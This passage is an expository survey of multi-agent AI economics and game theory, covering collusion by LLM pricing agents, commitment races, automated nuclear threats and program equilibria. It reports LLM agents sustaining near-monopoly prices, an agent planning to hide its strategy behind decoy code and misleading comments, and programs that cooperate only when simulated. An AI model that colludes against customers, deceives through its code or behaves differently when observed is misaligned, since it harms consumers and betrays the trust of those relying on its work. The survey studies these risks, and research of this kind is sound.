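Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both prompts made the user's long-run profit the agent's top priority. One added a warning against anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and included a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. A unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would charge 1.92. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69. With the prompt that warned against undermining profitability,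 they were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' profits came close to the monopoly level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of these were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about pricing. Sentences such as a warning against drastic price cuts raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small next to a monopolist's markup of 0.92, so concern about price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

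The agents also punished each other, but only mildly. If one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was on average about 1 cent lower with the warning prompt and 0.2 cents lower with the undercutting prompt. Punishments this small would not by themselves make undercutting a near-monopoly price unprofitable. An average over ordinary price changes could miss a harsher response to a large cut. Alternatively, the agents may have been too cautious to find out what a cut would earn.

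Another test supports the second possibility. Fish and colleagues told agents that profit now is always better than profit later. Rational players who care less about the future should find it harder to collude, because the punishment for undercutting comes after the gain. But the average price hardly moved (1.685 against 1.689), and the agents were more likely to mention price wars in their plans. Their behavior looks more like a habit picked up in training than a calculation about the value of cooperating.

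When one firm used the warning prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the undercutting prompt earned more. By choosing a prompt, an owner chooses how its delegate will compete, much as it would by choosing a manager's contract. The warning prompt produces the soft manager who suits a price-setting market, and rivals don't need to read the prompt because they can see how the agent behaves over 300 rounds. But an owner who expects a soft opponent may be tempted to pick the tougher prompt. Whether this raises the owner's profit in the long run depends on how much the soft agent adapts, and in these runs the soft agent did lower its prices.

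### Later tests and remaining doubts

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier, using the warning prompt. The average price was 1.79. Each firm's average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 at competitive prices and 33.75 under monopoly. GPT-5.2 still kept prices above the competitive level, but it captured less than half of the possible gain in profit, whereas GPT-4 had captured nearly all of it. Two models are too few to show that greater capability weakens collusion, but these results don't suggest that it strengthens it. In separate work from 2025, Fish and colleagues found that models from Anthropic and Google also kept prices above the competitive level, to varying degrees.

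The results also held when demand fluctuated and when one firm had a better product. In a similar experiment with auctions, agents made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when their prompt emphasised that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when it emphasised winning.

Collusion need not involve prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. The firms had memory but could not communicate, and they divided the market by each specialising in different products.

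All these markets are artificial, with a few sellers, a fixed set of products and no new competitors. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complexities. Evidence from actual firms is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who showed that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but firms could also have charged customers more because they had learned more about them.

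### Who pays for the sellers' cooperation

The arming game had only two parties, so any deal that both preferred was a Pareto improvement. A market also has customers, who can lose from a deal that both firms prefer. If the two firms in the quantity duopoly agree to make 3 units each instead of 4, each earns 18 instead of 16, so the owners gain 4 in total. Customers' benefit, measured as the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14, which is more than three times the owners' gain.

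Competition law is poorly suited to this problem. As Calvano and colleagues point out, it usually targets explicit agreements, and these agents make none. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers. When they tried this with ChatGPT in October 2024, it answered no. Many merchants could get the same reassurance, use the same model in good faith and still end up charging collusive prices. Regulators have begun to object to firms blaming the model. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, told an antitrust conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

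Giving customers AI agents of their own may not protect them. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. The strategies reinforced each other and harmed consumers, even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

### Markets where a shared intermediary changes nothing

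Competing firms could also hand their decisions to the same intermediary, such as a platform or a pricing service. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) ask which games still have only one possible outcome when players can do this, whatever the intermediary's goal.

The answer depends on what happens to a player who refuses to take part. A weak intermediary can't punish that player and keeps playing for the others as planned. A strong intermediary can direct all the others against the player who refused. In a prisoner's dilemma such as the arming game, a weak intermediary can sustain only mutual arming, because each state does better by refusing to take part and arming. A strong one can also sustain mutual restraint, which gives each state a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 it can guarantee itself.

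The quantity duopoly works in a similar way. Suppose a weak intermediary has both firms make 3 units. A firm that leaves and makes 4 earns 20 instead of 18, so the cartel collapses. If the intermediary picks a total output of *S*, the gains each firm would get from leaving alone to make 4 units add up to (*S* − 8)², so at least one firm wants to leave at any total other than 8. At a total of 8, the intermediary can still toss a coin to decide which firm makes 5 units and which makes 3, but each firm's expected profit stays at 16. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, the intermediary loses this option too, and Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's analysis gives a single outcome.

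They prove a similar result for contests, in which two sides spend effort to win shares of a prize, as in a research race or a lawsuit. Suppose each side's share of the prize equals its share of the total effort. In equilibrium, each side spends effort worth a quarter of the prize and gets half the prize. Both would rather spend almost nothing and still get half, but a weak intermediary can't arrange this, because if the sides agree to hold back, at least one gains by returning to its equilibrium effort. The same is true of any two-sided contest in which the shares always add up to the whole prize, provided it has an equilibrium where each side has one definite best choice.

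A strong intermediary can do more, but even it is powerless when each player can secure its equilibrium payoff alone, whatever the others do, and every other outcome lowers the players' total payoff, after suitable rescaling. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg illustrate this with two drivers who can pay for parking or risk a fine, where an inspector fines only the first offender found. If parking costs $10 and there are ten places to park, the fine would have to exceed $100 to make paying the better choice whatever the other driver does. But a fine of just over $20 makes any intermediary powerless, because two drivers who don't pay then lose more between them than the $20 they save. At least one would do better by paying, and the intermediary can't prevent that.

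Repeated pricing is closer to the strong intermediary case. Agents that see each other's prices every round can punish a price cut without a coordinator. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg note that when players see each other's moves less clearly, the set of outcomes they can sustain may shrink towards that of a weak intermediary. A regulator could therefore try to make it harder for agents to detect and punish price cuts, but sellers must show prices to customers, and competitors' agents can usually read them too.

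## Two states that race to commit first

An owner who visibly hires an aggressive manager gains because the rival sees the contract and cuts back. The economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying idea before the work on managers, arguing in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

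Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in that range suits both, so each has reason to hold out for a better one. The buyer can gain by making some of his own options worse. He makes a legally binding bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who knows this accepts $16,000.

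The tactic can fail if the seller pays the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, so it works only if the third party is hard to reach. It can also fail if the seller commits first to a price of $19,000.

A delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling points out that a principal can send a negotiator whose instructions nobody can change before time runs out, and let the other side see those instructions.

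### Firm or moderate

Two states, A and B, are dividing a stretch of sea worth 10. Each can take a moderate position or a firm one. A moderate state asks for half but will settle for 2 rather than fight. A firm state demands 8 and will fight if it gets less. A fight leaves both with nothing.

| | B is moderate | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is moderate** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A is firm** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

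This is a version of chicken. Each state would rather be firm if the other is moderate (a payoff of 8 instead of 5) and moderate if the other is firm (2 instead of 0). Mutual moderation isn't an equilibrium, because either state could gain 3 by turning firm.

If A can bind itself to being firm before B chooses, and B knows this, B does best by settling for 2, and A gets 8 without a fight. Committing first is therefore worth 6 more than coming second.

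Suppose neither state can see what the other has chosen. If B is firm with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 8(1 − *p*) from being firm and 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from being moderate. These are equal when *p* is 0.6, so in the game's mixed equilibrium, where both states choose at random, each is firm with that probability. Both are then firm 36 per cent of the time, and each state's expected payoff is only 3.2.

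Even states that can bind themselves perfectly may end up in this position. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins when the two sides bargain face to face. But a promise sent by letter binds its writer once it is signed, and the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two such letters cross in the post, neither side can accept the other's terms.

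Each state must therefore guess whether the other has already signed, or will sign before the first letter arrives. With the payoffs above, signing is the better choice if the chance of this is below 60 per cent. If each state puts the chance at 40 per cent, each expects 4.8 from signing and 3.8 from staying moderate, so both sign and get nothing.

If only some people belonged to the "cross my heart" culture, and everyone knew who they were, they would have an advantage over the rest. So if one state had a delegate that could bind itself, its rival would want one too. But once both have one, they may do worse than if neither could commit and they split the sea.

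### Why it can pay not to think

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI. Kokotajlo describes agents that weigh only the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless a reputation for giving in would hurt them more than resisting. In everyday life reputation usually matters more, so even a selfish child may refuse to hand over lunch money if paying would invite more bullying. But reputation may not outweigh the immediate threat when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough.

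For such agents, the order in which they learn about each other matters more than the order in which they act. Suppose A's delegate predicts that B's delegate will be firm. Even if B's delegate hasn't acted yet, A's delegate now expects a fight unless it yields, so it yields. If A's delegate had committed before making that prediction, B's delegate might have learned of the commitment and settled for 2 instead. Each delegate therefore has reason to commit before it learns much about the other, and to make its commitment known before the other commits.

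But thinking is also how an agent would discover which commitments are dangerous. Both sides would gain if both thought for longer before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, intending only to protect themselves. Their ideas of bullying differ slightly, and when they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

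One objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, which would make threats safer for them. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have committed to it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

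### Threats that nobody can call off

A leader who has threatened war can still decide at the last moment that it isn't worth fighting. In the sea dispute, B gets 2 if it yields while A stands firm, and 8 if it stands firm and A backs down. So B should defy a threat if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that A will back down.

Giving the decision to an AI system can remove this doubt, but as Hammond and colleagues point out, the threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. Leaders who want others to believe their threats then have a reason to give up the power to call them off, even though that power protects them from mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. An automatic launch rule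 tied to the same signal would have launched a nuclear strike.

The Soviet Union did build something close to such a rule. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was supposed to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Hammond and colleagues use Perimeter to illustrate a largely irrevocable commitment, but in this design the officer could still refuse to launch.

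A human who can refuse may not do so, though. Hammond and colleagues also describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more credible. They asked British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warns NATO countries not to help. Some respondents read an ambiguous threat, and others read an explicit nuclear threat that either humans or an automated system would carry out. Respondents found both kinds of explicit threat more credible than the ambiguous one, and were more willing to back down in response. There was at least some evidence in all three groups that automation strengthened a threat further, but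 the researchers call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

Answers about an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of how leaders would behave in a real one. The public's other answers suggest that the tactic could also hurt the side using it. An automated threat made people more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than an ambiguous threat did. A state that won one dispute this way could therefore face a better-armed rival in the next. Members of the public, though not the politicians, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. That belief could discourage a state from automating its weapons, but it could also make automated threats more frightening.

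### Conditional commitments

Conditional promises can solve the arming game, so they are an obvious remedy here. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that they are usually much harder for one side to make alone than unconditional promises, because it has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Suppose A manages to bind itself to be moderate if B is moderate and firm if B is firm. B then gets 5 from being moderate and nothing from being firm, so B chooses to be moderate and both states get 5.

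But A could have gotten 8 by committing to firmness unconditionally. And if B has already committed to firmness, A's conditional promise leads to a fight.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains why the remedy works better in one game than in the other. In the arming game, which he calls a collective action problem, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming and need only a way to get there. In a bargaining problem, the sides want different things. The states can split the sea 5–5, 8–2 or 2–8, and neither can improve on any of these without making the other worse off. A conditional commitment could enforce any of the three splits, since A could also promise to fight unless B accepts 2, so it doesn't settle which one the states should choose.

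Zhu and colleagues note that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. This may be impractical, and two agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

### Refusing to reward whoever commits first

Committing first benefits a state only because the other side gives in. DiGiovanni discusses a popular proposal to change this that he calls the Fair Policy. An agent binds itself to asking for no more than a fair share, and it refuses the other side's demands more often the greedier they are.

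In the sea dispute, B could announce that if A is firm, it will yield 60 per cent of the time and fight otherwise. A then expects 4.8 from being firm, less than the 5 it would get from mutual moderation. A would break even if B yielded 62.5 per cent of the time. The announcement therefore removes A's reason to commit to firmness without B having to threaten certain war. If A commits anyway, B expects only 1.2, instead of the 2 it would get by always yielding.

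This is the most promising reply, because it needs few resources and doesn't require either side to win a race. But it works only if A knows B's policy and adjusts to it. DiGiovanni asks why B should expect that, given that B has refused to adjust its own policy to A's. A may have committed earlier because it believed that most opponents give in, in which case B's policy leads to a fight 40 per cent of the time.

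B also cannot count on every capable agent arriving at the same policy. The best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so agents that have faced different opponents could learn different habits, each of which worked well against the opponents that agent faced.

Two agents can both follow the Fair Policy and still disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AI systems differ over which of two standard formulas to use. Suppose A and B share 100 units of water, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each gets 50 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained, so A gets about 67 units (two-thirds of 100) and B gets about 33 (two-thirds of 50).

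If A uses the second formula and B uses the first, their demands add up to about 117 units. B thinks A deserves 50 units but is asking for 67. To avoid rewarding the excess, B can accept A's demand no more than three-quarters of the time. The two sides would then fight at least a quarter of the time, even though both sincerely want to be fair.

The two states may also disagree about who committed first. If the order depends on what each side had already foreseen, A can say that its firmness is a response to a demand it expected from B, and B can say the same about A. A rule of punishing whoever commits first would then give each side grounds to punish the other. Dates wouldn't settle the dispute, because a commitment to resist bullying also has to be made early to be useful. Schelling similarly argues that stubbornness can defend against a threat if the other side sees it before making the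 threat, but that both sides lose if the other side commits anyway.

### Acting as if one had committed earlier

Updateless decision theory is meant to remove the need to hurry, because an updateless agent can always act later as though it had bound itself earlier. It follows the policy that would have seemed best before it learned what it now knows. If it discovers that a rival has committed to demanding 8, it can still refuse, because a policy of refusing might have discouraged the rival from making the demand.

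DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that never considered an obvious compromise. But the agent would have to be able to act this way when it mattered and to convince others that it would, and he considers both big assumptions. Even if both hold, two updateless agents would each set aside what they know about the other's demand, which returns them to the game where neither can see the other's choice. Each will be firm if it initially thought the other less than 60 per cent likely to be firm, and nothing ensures that these initial beliefs are accurate or the same.

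Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is itself like making many commitments at once. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad he could not bind himself to it.

### Would a superintelligence find this easy?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs), AIs far more capable than people, face no real time pressure. The post imagines two such systems, far apart in the universe, that learn about each other by running simulations. Each can take as long as it likes to choose its commitment, provided it doesn't look at the other's first. Both know that a greedy demand risks a clash, so both ask for about half. The post also claims that very simple agents that win by being unable to negotiate have no power in real life unless something more intelligent created them, and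 then one can deal with the creator.

Within four days the post's author had found a serious flaw. Suppose a careful agent plans to resist all threats except those from a rival that committed itself before it could have known about this exception. The agent seems to have good reason to yield to such a rival, since yielding avoids some fights and the exception can't encourage a rival that doesn't know about it. But if careful agents do make this exception, committing blindly becomes advantageous again, and the race can restart. The author retreated to a narrower claim, that a suitable rule could stop a small overlap between two demands from ending in disaster.

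States in a crisis also lack the unlimited time that the original argument assumed. And even a simple, inflexible program has considerable power if a state has connected it to its missiles. The other side could try to negotiate with the leaders who installed the program, but if those leaders have made it impossible to override, they have nothing left to offer.

### What more capable delegates change

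Better prediction should prevent some collisions when letters might cross, because a delegate that could tell whether the other side had already signed would never sign as well. But it would then settle for 2, while a cruder delegate that had committed without checking would get 8. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. A principal might therefore prefer a simple delegate whose stubbornness is easy to verify, or tell a clever one not to investigate its opponent.

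Faster commitments help only if the other side can verify them just as quickly. If each delegate can bind itself in a millisecond but needs a day to verify what the other has done, they have a whole day in which to make conflicting commitments without knowing it.

AI delegates could also make more exact threats. Schelling found it hard to imagine a firm commitment to a wage of $2.07½, because people would ask why it couldn't be $2.02¼. Human negotiators therefore tend to commit themselves to round numbers or to principles. A program could hold out for any figure. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent by backing threats with complicated conditions. In the sea dispute, a delegate could demand 9.9 instead of 8, since its rival would still prefer 0.1 to nothing. But a demand this close to the limit leaves almost no room for error, because the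 rival will fight if it cares even slightly about not giving in to threats.

Human commitments are also often vague, which lets people back down without admitting it. When an opponent wants to make a concession, Schelling advises helping it find a reading of its earlier position that allows the concession. A commitment written in code may leave no room for this. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly and openly, which would restore some flexibility. But a rival has less reason to yield to a threat if it expects it can renegotiate.

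DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. More destructive weapons might strengthen this tendency. If a fight left each state with −10 instead of 0, each would be firm 20 per cent of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and both would be firm only 4 per cent of the time. Each state's expected payoff would rise from 3.2 to 4.4. But this result depends on each state correctly judging how likely the other is to be firm. If each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is firm, each expects 6.2 from being firm and 4.7 from being moderate, so both commit to being firm and end up with −10.

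## Agents that read each other's code

Conditional promises of restraint would get two states out of the arming game, but only if each state could check that the other's promise was real. A computer program can serve as such a promise because it is both a set of instructions and a text that another program can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to show that rivals can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

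In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both states submit it in the arming game, both hold back and each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program arms and B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither state has a reason to switch.

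The states are as selfish as before and the payoffs haven't changed, but A's action now depends on B's program, whereas in the original game it was the same whatever B did. So if B arms, A will arm too.

This approach is fragile because the texts must match exactly. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives two examples in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). One programmer might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same as the other program but doesn't match its text. In both cases the two programs defect, although their programmers wanted the same thing. Two states could agree on one text beforehand, but this would be harder for real delegates, because they do far more than play this game and separate teams write them at different times.

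Looser comparisons make cheating easier. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that decide whether to cooperate based on what the other program does rather than on its exact text. LaVictoire, a co-author, traces the paper to an April 2013 workshop on probability and reflection. The paper's basic program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

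FairBot arms against a program that always arms, because no such proof exists. It treats a reworded copy of itself the same as an exact copy, because the proof is about behaviour. But when two FairBots meet, each is looking for a proof about a program that is also looking for a proof, which seems circular.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, gets around this. If a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement "both programs hold back", and suppose S has a proof. Each program would then find a proof that the other holds back, so both would hold back, and S would be true. The formal system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Each FairBot finds the proof and holds back, provided its search runs long enough.

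FairBot also cooperates with a program that always holds back, which earns FairBot's principal 2 when arming would have earned 3. A loyal delegate would presumably take the extra point. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that defects against programs that always hold back but still cooperates with its own copies.

The main difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

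### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also run its opponent to see what it does. If both programs always did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

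Suppose both states submit this program with the probability of outright cooperation set at 10 per cent. A's program usually simulates B's, which usually simulates A's, and so on, until one program holds back without simulating the other. The program that simulated it then holds back too, as does every program above it, so both states always hold back and get 2. The chain averages ten programs, including the one at the top, and about one chain in 200 goes through 50 or more simulations.

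If B instead submits a program that always arms, A's program holds back 10 per cent of the time and arms the rest. B then gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average, well below the 2 it gets when both hold back. Arming only some of the time also leaves B worse off. If B's program holds back with probability *q*, A's does so with probability 0.1 + 0.9*q*, and B gets 1.2 + 0.8*q* on average, which is highest when B always holds back.

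The table shows what B earns against each of the three programs that A might submit.

| B's program | A cooperates only with a copy | A cooperates on proof | A simulates (10 per cent outright) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same as A's, but reworded | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always arms | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Always holds back | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, with the simulation taking the place of the last round. In the arming game, both have a threshold of one half. Always arming against the program earns less than 2 as long as the chance of outright cooperation is below one half, meaning that each simulation is more likely than not to lead to another. In the repeated game, retaliation needed at least an even chance of another round.

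States that choose different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and a proof-based FairBot form a cooperative equilibrium with each other.

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others 90 per cent of the time starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and each of those starts another 1.8, so the process may never end. Simulating just one opponent at random may not help, because if A sees B defect, B may only be punishing C, so A can't tell which of them to punish.

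Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below 0.1 determines how many earlier rounds each program simulates. If it is the fourth number, the program simulates everyone in three earlier rounds and then responds to what they did. Each simulated program gets a shortened list, so it simulates fewer rounds and the process must stop. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, programs of this kind cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-copy method can.

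All of this assumes that a program behaves the same in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the difference would hold back in the simulation, arm in the real game and get a payoff of 3.

### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Tennenholtz also proved a general result, known as the folk theorem for program games. An outcome that the players could produce by acting independently, at random if they like, can be reached in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when all the others tried to hold its payoff down. The proof gives every player the same program, which contains the agreed plan and a punishment for each player who might submit something else. The name comes from a similar, older result about repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) explains that patient players who meet repeatedly can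 sustain any outcome of this kind. Programs make the same outcomes possible in a single meeting.

In the arming game, a state can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by arming. Under the theorem, mutual restraint can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can a plan in which B always holds back and A arms half the time. A then gets 2.5 on average and B gets 1, which is no better for B than mutual arming. B still can't do better by refusing the plan if A's program arms whenever B's program departs from it. Mutual arming is also an equilibrium, because a state whose rival has submitted "always arm" can't get more than 1.

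The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not which one the players will reach. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which the players reach none of the good ones. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals in one of three slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing.

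Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, which requests its principal's favourite slot but gives way to any program that never changes its choice. The best reply is to submit a program that always names one's own favourite slot. If both principals do this, one program names slot 1, the other names slot 2, and no meeting takes place. Being able to read each other's code doesn't help, because neither program has instructions to use what it reads.

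The principals face the commitment race again, because they must choose their programs before either program can read the other. Like other conditional commitments, these programs help less in a dispute over shares than in the arming game.

It also isn't clear, Oesterheld told Filan, how much a program should punish small lapses in cooperation. Against a rival that holds back 95 per cent of the time, the simulating program holds back 95.5 per cent of the time, so the lapse lowers the rival's payoff by only 0.04. Oesterheld also said that there is still no agreed formal definition of a "robust" program.

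### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote all the programs in these games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read and write these programs.

The reading test used 239 programs from a research library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and in a harder version they replaced every name in the code with a random string. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 12 models, got 88 per cent right with the strategy names disguised and 84.2 per cent in the harder version. Every model tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning did better with it. Mistral Small rose from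 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original code. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

An accuracy of 88 per cent would be enough for the arming game. Suppose A's delegate holds back when it predicts that B will, and arms otherwise. B then earns 1.76 on average from holding back and 1.24 from arming. Holding back is better for B whenever A's delegate is right more than 75 per cent of the time. Most of the models passed that threshold with step-by-step reasoning. But nobody had written the library's programs to fool a reader, and a rival's programmers might write theirs to do so.

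In the writing test, two agents played ten matches, and each wrote a new Python program before every match. An agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing, and its own program received the opponent's current code. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns a point, but collecting one of the opponent's colour also takes two points from the opponent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead their opponent where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

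Every type of agent generally scored best against the cooperative type. The plain score-maximisers and the deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of cooperative agents, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the plain score-maximisers eliminated both other types in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

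One agent wrote out a plan to deceive its opponent in the Coin Game. It had worked out that the opponent moved predictably, and it planned to exploit this by looking one step ahead. To disguise the look-ahead, it would include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule but never ran, and comments describing the real method as a slightly improved version of that rule. The program it wrote included the look-ahead but not the decoy or the comments. A more careful agent might have carried out the whole plan, and a rival's delegate would have had to trace the code to notice the deception.

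These experiments provide little evidence on whether stronger models cooperate more. Stronger models were better at reading code, but all the agents in the writing test ran on one model, Kimi K2, so that test could not compare stronger and weaker models. It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Each match had ten rounds, so agents could use ordinary retaliation, and their programs mostly stopped examining the opponent's code after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

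The same problem affects another experiment, which tested whether programs could recognise each other without being exact copies. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that judged the opponent's code by its similarity to their own. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and in 305 out of 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation. But the prompt had also suggested that the programs start by cooperating and fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive.

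### Strategies written in plain English

If a language model summarises the opponent's code, the players might as well submit summaries instead. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players submit their strategies as short documents in ordinary English. In each round, one player (the dictator) either splits 60 units equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy requires.

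The two players swap roles after the first round, so together the two rounds form a prisoner's dilemma. Glass assumes that extra units are worth less the more a player already has. If both share, each gets 6.87, and if both take, each gets 4.11. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43.

Glass entered nine strategies. Mirror, which shares only with players who would share with it, won with 59.06. Always sharing came eighth with 48.08, and always taking came last with 40.43 because every strategy except the one that always shares took from it. Six of the nine, including both unconditional strategies, were weakly dominated, meaning that for each, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

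These payoffs favor cooperation, since sharing gives the recipient five times what the dictator gives up. In the arming game, a side that holds back gives the other only twice what it gives up. But when Glass varied the ratio in a simulated population that started with equal shares of all nine strategies, defection nearly disappeared once the recipient's gain was slightly greater than the giver's loss.

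Even among strategies that reward cooperation, some pairs took from each other. Cooperation Coalition takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with them. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Players who always share also share with defectors, so Cooperation Coalition takes from them. Chivalry therefore takes from Cooperation Coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. Both strategies would share with an ordinary cooperator, but they treat players who always share differently.

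It is also a Nash equilibrium here for every player to always take, because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Glass argues that a player who thinks any strategy in the pool might turn up would never choose to always take, since another strategy does at least as well in every case. That is a good argument against choosing to always take in advance, but it is little help to a player already facing committed defectors.

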